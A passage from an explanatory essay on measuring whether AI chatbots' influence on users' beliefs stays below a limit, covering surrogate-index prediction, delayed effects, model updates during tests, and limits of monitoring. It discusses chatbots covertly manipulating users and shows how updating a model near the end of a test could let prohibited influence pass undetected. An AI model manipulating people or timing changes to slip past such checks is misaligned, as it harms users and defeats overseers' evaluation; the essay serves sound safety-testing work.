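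Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme that had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The method predicted a gain of about 1.1 points from the first three months of data, but its prediction was close to the true figure when it used a year and a half of data.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the short-term measurements. Two people with the same background and the same short-term answers must have the same expected opinion six months later, even if only one of them talked to the chatbot. A delayed effect breaks this assumption. In the earlier sleeper-effect example, the effect is zero at first but about 7 points five weeks later. Because the early answers are the same in both groups, the method predicts no later effect, however much data it has.

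The two data sets can't reveal the mistake, since neither records both who got the treatment and what happened to them later. Athey and colleagues show that if the part of the effect that bypasses the short-term measurements is at most c points, the prediction is wrong by at most c. When the early answers don't differ between the groups, the error can be the full c. So a developer who predicts zero and promises at most 2 points has to assume that no more than 2 points will appear later, which is what the test was supposed to show. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to examine how much the results depend on surrogacy.

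Better short-term measurements would help. If a delayed effect arises because people forget a warning but remember the arguments, researchers could survey them right after the conversation about what they remember of each. Users would know arguments that the control group had never heard, even if both groups supported the tax equally. But the second data set must contain similar cases. Athey and colleagues note that clicks on advertisements may predict purchases when the ads are informative but not when they are clickbait. Similarly, a relationship learned from honest persuasion might not hold for manipulation.

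Even the direction of the prediction can be wrong, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses as the "surrogate paradox". *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that such reversals are rare. In one exception, Facebook turned off some quality checks, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

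Technology companies' predictions often lead to the right decision, but a guarantee requires more. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. However, the predictions identified only 79% or 65%, depending on the analysis, of the changes that had a significant benefit after 63 days. A safety test that missed real effects this often would be of limited use. Sigerson and colleagues also conclude that validating such a prediction requires at least some long experiments, so a developer can't avoid waiting altogether.

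### When the product changes during the test

By the time of a six-month follow-up, the chatbot that participants talked to may no longer exist. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, using models that included Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and did the follow-up in September. Their results apply to conversations with the versions tested.

If people keep using the chatbot during the test, the developer has to decide whether to update it for them. Keeping participants on the old version produces a clear result, but for a product that other people no longer use. With updates, the test measures the effect of a particular sequence of versions, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of those versions as an unsolved problem.

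Updating the chatbot near the end of the test can also hide a violation. Suppose the old version adds 0.1 points of prohibited influence a week, the new one adds 0.6, and 80% of the accumulated effect survives each week. With the old version, the effect levels off at 0.5 points. If users have four weekly conversations with the new version before the final survey, the measured effect will be just under 2 points and the chatbot will pass. With continued use, the effect would rise toward 3 points.

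Both groups hear the same news during the test, so the comparison is fair for that period. But a test in a quiet spring doesn't show what would happen in an election campaign, when new evidence could make a small difference in belief much larger. Users may also repeat the chatbot's arguments to people in the control group. If this moves the control group by 1 point, a 3-point effect will look like a 2-point one.

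The people in a test may also differ from later users. Short experiments on a platform tend to include too many of its most active users, and survey experiments include only people who agreed to take part.

After release, a developer may have no suitable control group. Companies sometimes keep a random group of users on an older version for months, but comparing the two groups measures manipulation only if the older version is free of it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had such a version because they had added the covert persuasion themselves and could leave it out. A developer that doesn't know whether its ordinary chatbot manipulates people has no version it knows is free of manipulation. It could compare users with people who don't use a chatbot, but the difference would also include the effects of honest persuasion.

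### Experiment, monitoring and assumption

| Claim | Possible support |
|---|---|
| One version's average effect on the participants was below the limit on the survey dates | A large experiment with few dropouts |
| Eight weeks of regular use kept the average effect below the limit | A longer experiment with one fixed version |
| New versions have no larger immediate effect than the tested one | A short experiment after every update |
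| People don't use the chatbot more often, or for riskier subjects, than in the test | Monitoring after release |
| The effect stayed below the limit between surveys and among people who didn't return | Mostly assumption |
| The effect will stay below the limit after the last survey, with future versions and future news | Assumption |

Monitoring a chatbot's output cannot show what its users believed six months later. In the policy conversations Akbulut and colleagues studied, heavier use of manipulative tactics made no significant difference to people's beliefs, so counting these tactics is a poor substitute for measuring effects.

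Monitoring is more useful for finding rare, serious harm. If none of 3,000 participants in an experiment suffers such harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 people among ten million users. Complaints and reports from doctors could reveal some of these cases. But without a comparison group, the developer often could not tell which of them the chatbot had caused.
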